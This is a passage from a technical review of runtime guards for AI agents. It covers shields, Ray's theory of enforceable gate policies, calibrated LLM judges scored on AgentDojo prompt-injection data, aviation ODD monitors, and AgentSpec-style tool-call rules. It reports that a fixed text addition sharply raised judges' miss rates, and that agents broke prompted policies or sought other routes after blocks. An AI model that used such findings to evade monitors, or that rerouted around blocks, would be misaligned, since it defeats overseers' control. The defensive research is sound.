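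Shields get their extra power from a different source, a model of the environment. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a shield in advance from a safety rule and a simplified description of how the environment can behave. Their algorithm treats the problem as a game in which the environment picks each observation and the controller picks each action. It finds every state from which the controller can stay safe whatever the environment does within the model. During operation, the shield either offers the controller only actions that keep it in those states or replaces any action that would take it out of them.

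One of their examples is a water tank that must stay below 100 litres. Up to 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, possibly with no outflow, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds. Opening it at 94 litres could therefore bring the tank to 100. The shield blocks opening the valve above 93 litres, well before a monitor that checked only the current level would detect a problem.

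A shield doesn't need access to the inside of the controller. *Follow the STARs* (2025) contrasts this with methods that build the specification into the controller and must recompute the controller when the objectives or the environment change. But the shield's proof holds only while the environment behaves as the model allows. For example, if the pump could deliver 3 litres per second, the 93-litre limit would be too high. In the game that Alshiekh and colleagues solve, any observation that contradicts the model counts as a win for the controller, so the shield guarantees nothing after that point.

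### A spending cap as a counter

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, extends this theory to agents that call tools. The running example is an assistant that sends email and transfers money under three policies:

- It never emails personal data to a recipient who is not on an approved list.
- It never transfers more than a cap, c, to any one recipient in a day.
- After the user revokes its access, it sends nothing more.

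The gate bases its verdict on the actions that have already taken effect and the one that the agent proposes. The revocation rule needs only a flag. The cap needs a counter, s, for each recipient k and day w. The gate blocks a transfer of v if s + v > c, and otherwise allows it and adds v to the counter. With a cap of €1,000, it would work like this:

| Proposed transfer | Counter before | Total tested | Verdict | Counter after |
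|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, €400 to Ana | 0 | 400 | Allow | 400 |
| Monday, €500 to Ana | 400 | 900 | Allow | 900 |
| Monday, €200 to Ana | 900 | 1,100 | Block | 900 |
| Monday, €300 to Ben | 0 | 300 | Allow | 300 |
| Monday, €100 to Ana | 900 | 1,000 | Allow | 1,000 |
| Tuesday, €200 to Ana | 0 | 200 | Allow | 200 |

The blocked transfer leaves the counter unchanged because no money moved. The arithmetic is exact, but it depends on two facts from outside the gate. Ray requires a trusted clock to supply the day, since an agent that set the date itself could label Monday's transfer as Tuesday's. The gate also has to identify the recipient correctly. If Ana had two account numbers and the gate treated them as two people, she could receive €2,000.

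### Which policies a gate can enforce

Ray's main theorem concerns a gate that receives correct answers to a fixed list of yes-or-no questions, called oracle predicates, such as "Is this recipient on the approved list?" If at least one run can satisfy a policy, a deterministic gate built from registers and counters can enforce it soundly and transparently if and only if the policy is a safety property and a machine of the same kind, using the same answers, can recognise every partial run that has not yet broken it.

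One direction of the proof constructs a gate that runs the recognising machine alongside the agent and blocks any action that would move the machine into a "bad" state. This gate stops every violation and never blocks a compliant run.

For the other direction, suppose a gate enforces a policy that is not a safety property. Then some endless run violates the policy even though every finite beginning of that run can be continued into a compliant one. The gate must allow each action in the run, because blocking it would also block a compliant run. By induction, the gate allows the whole run, which violates the policy, so no such gate exists. The gate also serves as the recognising machine, since the runs it never interferes with are exactly those that have not yet violated the policy.

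The same argument applies to gates that make random choices if soundness and transparency must hold with probability one. Under that condition, randomness doesn't let a gate enforce anything beyond safety properties.

A gate that can only allow or block actions can't enforce the rule "every payment is eventually confirmed". If it allows a payment, the confirmation may never come, and the gate can't take the money back. If it blocks the payment, it may have stopped one that would have been confirmed. An edit automaton could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived, but only if somebody can confirm a payment that hasn't happened yet. A designer who controls the process can change the rule to "make no payment without a prior confirmation", which is a safety property that the gate can enforce using only a record of confirmations.

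### Whether a rule set can ever fire

Developers who write many rules want to check in advance whether the rules can ever block anything. Ray proves that no program can do this for every rule set if the rules may use two counters that can be increased, decreased and tested for zero. Two such counters can simulate any computer program, so the check would require solving the halting problem. The gate can still enforce these rules one action at a time.

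The question becomes decidable for a smaller language in which counters only go up and rules compare them only with fixed numbers. Once a counter has passed its cap, its exact value no longer matters, so the tool needs to consider only finitely many values. Each recipient's counter is also independent, so the tool needs to examine only one recipient. The analysis needs memory that grows polynomially with the size of the rules, but it may take a very long time. This language can express spending caps, rate limits, "log in before access" and "send nothing after revocation". It can't express a budget that refunds can replenish, because that counter has to go down.

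### Misses against false blocks

A trained model has to score each email for the risk that it contains personal data, because a counter cannot detect this. The gate then blocks every email that scores at or above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false blocks but lets through more emails that contain personal data.

For each miss rate β, Ray defines roc(β) as the lowest false-block rate that any rule can achieve with the same information. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a statistical result from 1933, shows that the best rule ranks cases by how much more likely the information is under a violation than under a compliant action, and blocks from the top of the ranking down.

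Suppose a judge returns only "high" or "low". It marks 90% of violations and 20% of compliant actions as high. Blocking the high scores gives a 10% miss rate and a 20% false-block rate. To halve the misses using only these scores, the gate would also have to block half of the low-scoring actions at random. That lowers the miss rate to 5% but raises the false-block rate to 20% + 40% = 60%.

A wrapper that uses only the same information as the judge cannot improve on this curve, because it is one of the rules over which Ray takes the minimum. New information can improve the curve. If the gate's input also included who wrote the instruction behind an action, the best possible rule would do at least as well as before, and often better. A particular model might still do worse, because extra text can make it less accurate.

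Ray's experiments show how much the missing information can matter. In the main test, 23 judges scored 97 ordinary user requests and 35 attackers' goals from AgentDojo, a benchmark of indirect prompt injection. The judges saw only these instructions, not the tool calls or the history. The probability that a judge scored a random attack above a random user request (its AUC) ranged from 0.66 to 0.86. Larger models were not consistently better, although the test was too small to detect modest differences. Some attackers' goals looked harmless, and nothing in their wording showed that they came from an attacker.

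In another test, Ray made 123 pairs of cases with identical tool calls and identical text. The cases in each pair differed only in whether the instruction came from the user or from a tool's output. A judge that saw only the call would score 50%. Given the context, a 7-billion-parameter model gave the unauthorised version the higher risk score in 116 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter model did so in only 15 and tied on the other 108.

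### What a calibrated threshold promises

Ray also gives a method for setting the threshold with a guarantee, based on conformal risk control. The operator collects n actions known to be violations and has the judge score them. If an episode has at most H steps and the operator will accept an unsafe episode with probability δ, the threshold is the score in position

⌊(n + 1) δ / H⌋,

counting from the lowest and rounding down. The gate blocks everything at or above that score. The probability of an unsafe episode is then at most δ, whatever the distribution of the scores.

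This is an average over possible calibration samples and future episodes, so a particular threshold may do worse. It also requires future violations to be exchangeable with the calibration violations, meaning that nothing systematically distinguishes the two groups apart from their labels as old and new.

The guarantee does not ensure that the gate is useful. If the formula gives position zero, the gate prevents violations by blocking every action. At δ = 5%, this happens with fewer than 19 known violations for a single step and fewer than 399 for 20 steps. Calibrating on whole episodes avoids the division by H but requires the episodes to be exchangeable.

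The 23-judge test used half of the data for calibration at a time, which left at most 18 violations to calibrate on. That was too few for δ = 5%, so every judge's gate blocked everything. At δ = 10%, the gate using Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, missed about 1% of the attacks and blocked 78% of the legitimate requests. At δ = 20%, it missed 13.8% of the attacks, but the upper confidence limit was 26.4%, so the test couldn't confirm that the gate met the 20% target.

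The guarantee also fails if an attacker can change the text that the judge reads. Ray bounds the damage at δ + Hη, where η is the largest increase in the miss rate that the attacker can cause at any threshold. Nobody has a method for verifying η for arbitrary rewording. In a test, one short, fixed addition to the text raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of eleven judges, and the results for the other three were inconclusive. Such an attack would not affect the spending cap or the revocation rule, because they don't use the judge's score.

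### When a block changes what comes next

The theory so far assumes that proposals don't depend on the gate's earlier decisions. But a refusal is a form of feedback, and it changes what the agent proposes next. The agent may give up, ask the user, or try another route to the same result.

Ray uses two small systems to show why offline scores can't predict the outcome of adding a gate. In both, the agent's first proposal is a violation half the time, and the judge gives every proposal the same score. If the first proposal is allowed, the next is always compliant, so the two systems produce identical logs when run without a gate. But after a block, one agent proposes no more violations, while the other's next proposal is again a violation half the time.

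A gate that must never let a violation through has to block the first proposal in both systems. With the first agent, it can then stop blocking, so it blocks an average of 0.5 compliant actions per run. With the second agent, it has to block again, which raises the average to 1 compliant action per run. Data collected without a gate cannot reveal this difference, however much is collected, because the agents differ only after a block.

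When somebody has a model of how the agent responds, the best gate takes the future into account. Let p be the probability that the current proposal is a violation, w the cost of blocking a compliant action, and λ the cost assigned to an unsafe outcome. The gate should block when

λp − w(1 − p) ≥ Γ,

where Γ is the expected future cost after a block minus the expected future cost after an allowance. If a block tends to provoke something worse, Γ is positive and the gate needs stronger evidence before it blocks.

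Memory of earlier scores can also reduce the number of compliant proposals a gate blocks. Ray worked out a two-step example in which the second proposal always got the same score, but was far more likely to be a violation if the first had scored high. With the chance of an unsafe run limited to 5%, a gate with memory of the first score blocked 0.55 compliant proposals on average. A gate that used only the current score and the step number blocked 0.86, and one with the same threshold at both steps blocked 1.14.

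Ray then put gates into AgentDojo's full agent loop and ran 949 episodes in each condition. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and the judges were the 3-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter models from the same family, with different thresholds.

| Gate | Tool calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 (4.7%) | 25.4% |
| 7B judge, threshold 0.7 | 12% | 30 (3.2%) | 24.3% |
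| 3B judge, threshold 0.5 | 78% | 4 (0.4%) | 18.0% |

The 3B gate stopped most of the attacks, but a gate that blocked 78% of calls at random would also have stopped many. In the office-work tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a gate, the 3B gate blocked 85% of calls and reduced task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%. The 7B gate's effect on attacks was not statistically significant across all the tasks. Gemma-2-9B, the reference judge in the offline test, didn't significantly reduce attacks at any of the three thresholds Ray tried in the loop. The mismatch between the offline and in-loop results may come partly from feedback and partly from the judge having to score tool calls instead of instructions.

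Ray looked for feedback directly by running 389 cases with and without a gate and comparing the results for each case. For the 3B gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. For the 7B gate, the figures were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking steered the agent into them.

The data don't quite establish that. Without a gate, 45 attacks succeeded on these cases in the main experiment and 38 in the rerun, although the settings were nominally the same. Some cases evidently change outcome by chance. Running each case repeatedly without the gate would show how many do, and only changes beyond that number would be evidence of feedback. The mathematical result about the two systems doesn't depend on this experiment.

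### What this means for a boundary check

Ray's experiments concern the text of instructions and individual tool calls, and none tests a check of the environment. The theorems also apply to such a check, but engineers have to add readings of the environment to the record that the gate uses. Ray's predicates depend on the agent's past actions and its current proposal, which don't show whether somebody has redirected a database connection. Ligatti and colleagues warn that a monitor may fail to enforce a policy that depends on outside facts hidden from it.

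With those readings, "make no write while the latest reading is outside the ODD" is a safety property that a gate can enforce exactly. But the database's owner wants "make no write while the server is outside the ODD", which a gate can enforce only to the extent that something measures the server's state correctly and recently enough.

If the reading can be wrong, a boundary check faces the same trade-off between misses and false blocks as a learned judge, even though its rule is fixed. In the extreme case, the check uses information unrelated to the environment, such as request wording that would be the same on any server. Then roc(β) = 1 − β, and the check can catch 90% of out-of-domain states only by blocking 90% of in-domain ones.

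"The environment never leaves the ODD" is also a safety property, because a finite record can show an exit and later events don't erase it. But no gate on the agent's actions can enforce it, because the gate can't stop the environment from changing, just as Schneider's monitor can't enforce a deadline in seconds because it can't stop time. Ray notes that later work in the same tradition separates the actions a monitor can control from those it can only observe.

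A shield can give some protection if conditions change no faster than a known rate. Suppose the ODD allows a migration only during a maintenance window that closes at 06:00. If the migration takes up to 20 minutes and a rollback up to 10, a gate that blocks the migration from starting after 05:30 leaves time for both. This cutoff works like the 93-litre limit on the tank and depends just as much on the model being right. If an emergency can close the window without notice, no starting time guarantees enough time to finish. The gate can then enforce only a rule about the agent's response, such as "after the window closes, allow only the rollback".

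Forecasts could provide earlier warnings. In *Watchdogs and Oracles*, Ferrando (2025) proposes that language models predict likely next events for a monitor built with formal methods. The monitor would discard predictions it could not verify. Ferrando offers this as a research direction and has not tested it.

Even a rule about the response needs more than a gate that blocks actions. Ray's theorem assumes that a block has no effect on the outside world. This assumption is reasonable for an unsent email, but not for a half-finished migration, which needs a tested fallback.

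The conformal guarantee is also harder to use here because it needs examples of out-of-domain states that resemble the ones the agent will meet. An operator can collect these for a known hazard, such as a connection that leads to the wrong server. But an ODD also excludes conditions that nobody has thought of, and the operator has no examples of those to set a threshold with.

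## An aviation experiment comparing operating-condition checks with learned monitors

Dario and colleagues tested three monitors on one task, in which a vision model finds the runway in a picture taken from a landing aircraft. They measured how many errors the monitors catch and how much correct work they block. One monitor applies a fixed rule to the aircraft's position and attitude (how it is tilted and turned). The other two use limits learned from training data. The evidence concerns only the environment and the vision model's response to it. The experiment has no language model, plan or tool call, so it bears on LLM agents only by analogy.

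### Three monitors in series

The vision model is YOLOv5-n, a small neural network that outputs a box around each runway it detects. The operating conditions come from Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, a paper that translates limits on the aircraft into properties of its camera images. The written ODD has four conditions. The runway has distinctive markings, the aircraft is inside the landing cone of exactly one runway, the whole runway is visible, and the weather is clear, in daylight. Six ranges define the cone:

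| Parameter | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Distance along the approach track | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Vertical path angle | −3.8° to −2.2° |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° |
| Yaw | −10° to 10° |

Before the detector runs, the first monitor checks the aircraft's six values against these ranges, without using the image. In service, the values would come from satellite positioning and inertial sensors. In the experiment, they came from the records of the program that generated the images, so they were exact, and the results don't account for errors in estimating them.

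The second monitor also runs before the detector, but it uses only the image. It computes brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. Dario and colleagues fitted a distribution to each property across the training images and set cutoffs to exclude the extremes, for example the outermost 1%. An image fails if any of the four values is beyond its cutoff.

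The third monitor runs after the detector. For each box the detector outputs, it compares the values in the network's last internal layer with those recorded for correct detections during training. The recorded values form clusters, and the monitor rejects a detection whose values fall outside the range of every cluster.

After training, all three monitors are deterministic. They differ in what they examine and in whether their limits come from an engineer or a dataset.

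The images come from LARD, a public collection that Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues described in *LARD* (2023). Dario and colleagues discarded just over a third of the training images because they were outside the cone. They trained the detector on 6,410 of the remaining images and used 1,458 for validation, with different runways in each group. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways, including some images taken from outside the cone.

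### What the scores count

The three scores come from Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*. Dario and colleagues simplified them for single images. They count the detector as wrong on an image if it misses the runway or reports one that isn't there. A reported box must match the true one closely: the area the two share has to be at least 70% of the area they cover together. As shares of all test images, the scores are:

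- **Safety gain:** images on which the detector is wrong and the monitor rejects them.
- **Residual hazard:** images on which the detector is wrong and the monitor accepts them.
- **Availability cost:** images on which the detector is right and the monitor rejects them.

Safety gain plus residual hazard equals the error rate of the unmonitored detector. Every monitor is scored against the detector's mistakes, so rejecting an out-of-domain image counts against the rule check if the detector happens to get that image right, even though the rule is meant to reject such images.

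The original version of safety gain compares expected future safety with and without the monitor, so it can be negative if a rejection itself creates danger. The simplified version assumes that every rejection is harmless, so it is never negative. That assumption is doubtful close to the ground, where a pilot may have little time to take over. The simplified version also scores each image separately, although a landing system receives a stream of images and could probably lose one more safely than a hundred in a row.

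### Results on ordinary images

Without a monitor, the detector was wrong on 20.2% of the test images. The last two columns below follow from the published scores.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Images rejected | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | 20.2% |
| Landing cone | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 20.5% | 19.6% |
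| Image properties | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.1% | 19.9% |
| Internal features | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 10.6% | 18.1% |
| Cone and image | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 34.9% | 19.5% |
| Cone and internal | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 27.7% | 17.6% |
| Image and internal | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 27.3% | 18.0% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 40.8% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors caught 48% of the detector's errors. But they also rejected 41% of all images, and rejecting that many at random would catch about 41% of the errors. The detector was still wrong on 17.7% of the images that passed all three monitors.

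The landing cone was hardly better than chance at predicting errors. The detector was wrong on 22.4% of the images outside the cone and 19.6% of those inside, a difference that could be luck in a sample of this size. The check on internal features predicted errors best, with the detector wrong on 38% of the images that the check rejected.

Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement one another, since the combined safety gain (0.097) comes close to the sum of the separate gains (0.127). This is weaker evidence than it seems, because three unrelated monitors with the same individual catch rates would together reach about 0.102 even if each picked its images at random. A combined gain close to the sum shows that the monitors reject different images, but not that each detects a different cause of error.

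The weak result for the cone is probably due in part to the dataset. LARD contains only approaches and landings, so an image outside the cone may not be far outside it. The rule still has a purpose, which is to determine whether the test evidence applies. Before this experiment, nobody could have assumed that the error rate outside the cone was 22.4%. Now that they know the rate, engineers could consider widening the domain, which would reduce the loss of availability. That loss also depends on how often aircraft leave the cone. A fifth of the test images were outside it, which may well be a larger share than on routine approaches.

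Dario and colleagues themselves judge that the monitors leave too little availability for use in safety-critical systems.

### Corrupted images and unmonitored weather

In a second test, they altered the same 2,212 images with five corruptions: excess brightness, defocus blur, frosted-glass blur, fog and random noise. Each had three severities, which made 33,180 images. The position and attitude data stayed the same, so the cone check could not detect any of the changes, and they tested only the two learned monitors. A selection of the results:

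| Corruption | Errors without a monitor | Image properties: gain / cost | Internal features: gain / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, small | 0.242 | 0.089 / 0.311 | 0.050 / 0.076 |
| Fog, large | 0.293 | 0.281 / 0.666 | 0.080 / 0.090 |
| Frosted blur, medium | 0.386 | 0.060 / 0.134 | 0.062 / 0.108 |
| Noise, small | 0.319 | 0.319 / 0.679 | 0.039 / 0.114 |
| Noise, large | 0.816 | 0.816 / 0.184 | 0.047 / 0.085 |

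The image check caught every error caused by noise, but only by rejecting practically every noisy image. It did the same in six of the fifteen conditions. Rejecting nearly all images is reasonable for heavy noise, where the detector fails on 82% of them, but for light noise it discards many images that the detector handles correctly, since the detector succeeds on 68%.

Medium frosted blur nearly doubled the detector's error rate compared with clean images, but the image check rejected only 19% of the blurred images, the same share as before blurring. None of the four properties it measures changed enough to raise the rejection rate.

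The internal-feature check, which had done best on clean images, caught only about 6% of the errors under heavy noise. Dario and colleagues attribute this to the check's dependence on the detector, since whatever disturbs the detector also disturbs the features the check uses. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a more specific internal check for the same kind of task. It would identify the meaningful features the network's answer depends on and discard any prediction made without them.

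The fog results also show the effect of having no sensor for part of an ODD. The written domain excludes fog, so every foggy image should have been rejected, but the image generator recorded no weather and the rule check tested only the cone. The image check accepted 60% of the images in light fog. It rejected 95% in heavy fog, but the scoring counted most of those rejections against it because the detector had found the runway. A rule connected to a visibility sensor could have rejected all the foggy images, once someone had chosen a threshold.

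The rule check covered one of its four written conditions, and the image check was a deliberately simple method that treats each property separately, so the experiment doesn't compare the best fixed check with the best learned one. A stronger learned monitor might have caught the frosted blur.

*LARD 2.0* (2026), a newer version of the dataset, narrows the approach cone, divides it into segments and covers airports with several runways. It labels images as inside the ODD or in an extended ODD. Researchers could use those labels to measure how quickly a detector gets worse as the aircraft leaves the ODD.

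### Flight tests further outside the domain

*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes drone flights in which leaving the operational design domain (ODD) mattered much more. Their detector looks for people on an air taxi's landing site, and mannequins stood in for the people. Its ODD requires a height of 20 to 50 metres, a speed of at most 10 metres per second, a camera within 10° of vertical, and a position inside a permitted area. The monitor has to estimate even the height, because satellite positioning doesn't give height above the ground. It subtracts the ground elevation on a stored map from the satellite altitude.

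Six of the twelve flights deliberately broke these limits, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45°. Torens and colleagues labelled 587 of the 6,993 recorded images by hand. Across all 587, precision (the share of detections that were real) was 0.74 and recall (the share of mannequins detected) was 0.51. Across those inside the ODD, precision was 0.96 and recall was 0.87.

This is good evidence that simple limits on height, speed and angle can separate conditions where a detector works from conditions where it doesn't. It is weaker evidence of the check's value in operation, because mannequins in the discarded images no longer count as missed, and Torens and colleagues don't report how many images the filter removed. They also hadn't connected the monitor to the autopilot.

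On the last flight, Torens and colleagues put three layers of transparent tape over the lens. The planned height, speed and camera angle were all within limits, so the ODD rules gave no warning of the blur. Brightness, saturation and entropy barely changed either. But the edge measure stayed at or below 0.01 with the tape and at or above 0.1 without it, so a fixed threshold between the two would have caught the fault. EASA's guidance, which the team follows, is to monitor both the range and the distribution of inputs, so the two kinds of check are meant to be used together.

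### Learning the boundary from failures

Engineers can define a landing cone because they know which positions are normal for a landing. They may not know which conditions matter for a black-box model, whose training data and inner workings are unknown to them. Researchers have tried to learn the boundary by running the system in simulation and recording where it fails. The resulting ODD covers the conditions where the system appears to work, which may differ from those its designers specified.

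Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, studied TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing neural network that estimates how far a taxiing aircraft is from the runway's centreline. They ran 500 simulations and trained a decision tree, a series of simple tests on measured conditions, to predict when the aircraft would stray. When the tree raised an alert, control switched to a stand-in for a human pilot. They weighted the training so that the tree would miss fewer dangerous situations but give more false alarms.

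The first tree used weather, time of day and starting position. It gave most of its alerts on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's own shadow caused errors in the network's output. The aircraft still left the runway in many simulations, near a marking where long black skid marks covered the centreline. The tree had no input that described skid marks, so Torfah and colleagues added one. The new tree gave an alert after ten time steps over skid marks, and the safe controller steered the aircraft back.

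The simulator could report skid marks directly, whereas a real aircraft would need a sensor or a map to locate them. A database agent's boundary check would also lack an input it needs if a long-running backup made migrations fail and nobody had included backups among the conditions. More runs would not help until somebody added that input.

Later work changed how the monitors learn and how they can respond to danger. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* presents a method for learning a monitor that predicts when a system is about to leave its ODD, and refines the monitor using counterexamples. In *Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy*, Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a monitor to choose among several driving networks. It picks the one least likely to break a safety rule, based on the weather, time of day, road type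 and distance to other road users. If none seems safe enough, it switches to a slower fail-safe controller.

Luque-Cerpa and colleagues tested this in two simulated driving tasks, lane keeping and driving among cars and pedestrians. In one setting, each of 15 networks had trained on a different narrow set of conditions. Safety improved as they tolerated more unnecessary switches to the fail-safe. With the tolerance raised as high as 30%, at most 80% of runs obeyed the safety rule in the first task and 70% in the second. Monitors based on logistic regression, a simple statistical formula, did better than neural-network monitors trained on the same amount of data. The monitor could not reliably choose between networks trained for heavy rain at noon and at sunset, because the two contexts were so similar and both networks drove about equally well in them.

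## Experiments with fixed checks on LLM agents

Most experiments with fixed checks on LLM agents test rules about the agent's tool calls. A few include rules about its surroundings but don't compare those surroundings with a written ODD.

### A rule between the agent and its tools

Ordinary software carries out the calls that a language model writes, so a developer can put a check between the model and its tools. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) does this for agents built with LangChain, a widely used software framework. It interrupts the agent before each action, after each observation and when the agent finishes its task.

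One of their rules covers bank transfers:

- **Trigger:** the agent is about to call the transfer tool.
- **Predicate:** the recipient is not a family member.
- **Enforcement:** the user has to inspect the transfer.

Suppose a user asks the agent to send $100 to Bob. When the model proposes the transfer, AgentSpec pauses the agent and runs a function that looks Bob up. If Bob is the user's son, the transfer goes ahead. Otherwise, the user has to confirm it, and a refusal ends the task. As with the spending cap, the rule works only if the function identifies the recipient correctly.

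A rule can also stop the agent, run a substitute action or have the language model re-examine its plan. In the last case, the outcome depends on the model again, although the trigger and predicate are still fixed. Evaluating the predicates took less than 3 milliseconds on average, while a coding agent's run took about 25 seconds.

### Rules about the call itself

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on a coding agent, using 30 risky instructions in each of 25 categories. AgentSpec's rules examine the program that the agent is about to run. The agent tried to run a program in 422 of the 750 cases, and a rule fired in 333 of those 422.

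No rule fired in two categories, because the agent had not followed the instruction and its programs lacked the flaw. Without those categories, the rules caught 333 of 364 programs, or 91%, which fits the reported figure of "over 90%". Of the 31 programs they missed, 22 were in one category, side-channel flaws, which leak secrets indirectly, for example through timing.

Human reviewers judged 58 of the 333 flagged programs harmless and let them run. All 750 instructions were risky, so the test didn't measure how often the rules would interrupt ordinary programming.

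For a simulated household robot, the rules check the planned action and the object involved. One rule lets the robot pour liquid only onto items on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants. That rule covered 96 of the 250 dangerous tasks. Without AgentSpec, the robot carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions in a category; with AgentSpec, it carried out none in any of the ten categories. Success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Wang and colleagues wrote their rules from descriptions of the risks in the benchmarks, so these results concern known hazards.

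When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules, they caught 87% of the risky programs, but some recognised only the sensitive files named in the model's examples. A rule meant to prevent dangerous pouring banned all pouring. Running a rule deterministically does not correct mistakes made by the person or model that wrote it.

### How much of a policy fixed rules can cover

An organisation also needs to know how many of its requirements it could write as rules. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) begins with a survey of 80 non-robotics benchmarks for the security and safety of tool-using agents. Of these, 49 (61%) gave the agent no safety requirements. Another 19 (24%) gave only goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word.

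Together, these make up the 85% that state no verifiable requirements. Five more were unclear, and the remaining seven (9%) have requirements verifiable from the agent's actions. For example, an airline agent must not cancel a booking if the passenger has already flown part of it.

Scores are hard to interpret when the requirements behind them are missing. One sales benchmark expects the agent to refuse, on privacy grounds, to assess whether a lead is qualified in light of "recent discussions". It also expects the agent to answer a nearly identical question, so no single rule fits both labels. A boundary check's scores are hard to interpret for the same reason if the ODD isn't written down.

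Hong and colleagues then classified the requirements in three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Requirements | Enforceable by fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, airline customer service | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| CAR-bench, in-car voice assistant | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| MedAgentBench, medical records | 57 | 34 (60%) |
| All three | 126 | 93 (74%) |

The medical benchmark had no safety policy, so language models generated one, partly through an automated hazard analysis. The overall figure depends heavily on this generated policy. In the two benchmarks that already had policies, fixed rules could enforce 59 of 69 requirements, or 86%.

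Simple rules are enough for 88 of the 93 enforceable requirements (95%). These rules compare a call's arguments with stored records, restrict the output format, require confirmation through a fixed prompt, or replace the model's reply with standard text. The other five requirements need rules about the order of actions or where information may flow.

Four kinds of requirement resisted fixed rules:

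- **Persona and style:** a medical assistant has to remain neutral.
- **No hallucination:** an airline agent may give only information that came from the user or its tools.
- **Procedure:** the agent has to collect the customer's details before the details of the trip.
- **Common sense:** the agent may offer compensation only if the customer "explicitly" asks for it.

A rule about order is usually a safety property, which a gate can enforce, but the steps in the procedural example are questions in a conversation, and a fixed rule can't reliably recognise them in free text. Developers can sometimes rewrite a requirement to avoid this problem. Hong and colleagues suggest unlocking the compensation tool only when the customer's reply is exactly "compensation". A gate can enforce that, but the tool would stay locked for a customer who asks for money back in any other words.

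### What happened with and without the rules

Hong and colleagues ran the three benchmarks with GPT-5 and also ran the airline tasks with GPT-4o. A language model played the user. The agent always had the full policy in its prompt. In the runs without guardrails, the rules recorded violations but did not block them.

| Tasks | Model | Runs with a violation, no guardrail | Task success without guardrail | Task success with guardrail |
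|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50) | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline (50) | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant (100) | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records (300) | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| Medical records, manipulative user (50) | GPT-5 | 62% | Not measured | Not measured |

The medical agent in the table had eight dedicated tools. When it wrote its own web requests instead, as in the original benchmark, it violated a rule in 39% of ordinary tasks and 78% of tasks with a manipulative user. Its success rate on ordinary tasks was 64%.

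With the guardrails on, the violation rate was zero in every test. This result was guaranteed because the same rules block calls and define violations, so any error in a rule is also an error in the measured rate.

The rates without guardrails are more informative. Models that had the rules in their prompt still broke them in 20% to 78% of tasks. These rates are partly due to the scoring, which also counted a run as unsafe if the agent couldn't supply a detail the check needed, such as the customer's ID. The rate fell from 52% with GPT-4o to 20% with GPT-5, so newer models would probably do better.

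Task success rose in every comparison. The gains were statistically significant for the car assistant and for the medical agent with dedicated tools. The two airline gains and the medical agent's gain over the version that wrote its own requests were not significant and could be due to chance. The results are good evidence that the checks do not greatly reduce usefulness, at least on these tasks.

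Hong and colleagues read the agents' logs and suggest that the error messages account for the gains. When a call is rejected, the agent learns from the message which requirement the call broke and can then try a permitted route. If they are right, part of the benefit comes from feedback.

These rules test a call's arguments against stored records. For example, the airline agent can cancel a ticket only if the user's ID matches the ticket owner's. The rule also uses a fact about the world, whether the passenger has already flown, but only to judge a single cancellation.

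### When a gate helps and when it gets in the way

*Reason Less, Verify More*, by Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), investigates why blocking calls can make an agent more successful. It uses the same airline benchmark with GPT-4o mini, a small model. The airline tools execute any well-formed call, even one that breaks the airline's policy. In 78% of the agent's failures, the database ended up wrong but no tool had returned an error, so nothing prompted the agent to fix the mistake.

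The gates read the tool's name, the arguments and the current database, then allow the call or reject it with a reason. Four gates cover eligibility for cancellation, baggage allowances, changes to the number of passengers, and writing to a record the agent has not read.

Over 250 runs, the gates raised task success from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repetition with 750 runs gave a similar gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, as the share of tasks that succeeded in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. Hong and colleagues had also found a 12-point gain with GPT-4o on the airline tasks, but they ran each of the 50 tasks only once, which was too few runs to rule out chance.

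Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate fired, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be due to chance.

Reddy and colleagues then compared each rejected call with the benchmark's correct solution. A rejection counted as correct if the solution also avoided that call. They also removed the gates one at a time from a set of five:

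| Gate | Rejections | Correct rejections | Change in task success when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | 161 | 100% | −2 points |
| Read before writing | 90 | 78% | +3 points |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 5% | +3 points |
| Basic-economy fares (not in the final four) | 18 | 83% | +6 points |
| Passenger count | 9 | 100% | +4 points |

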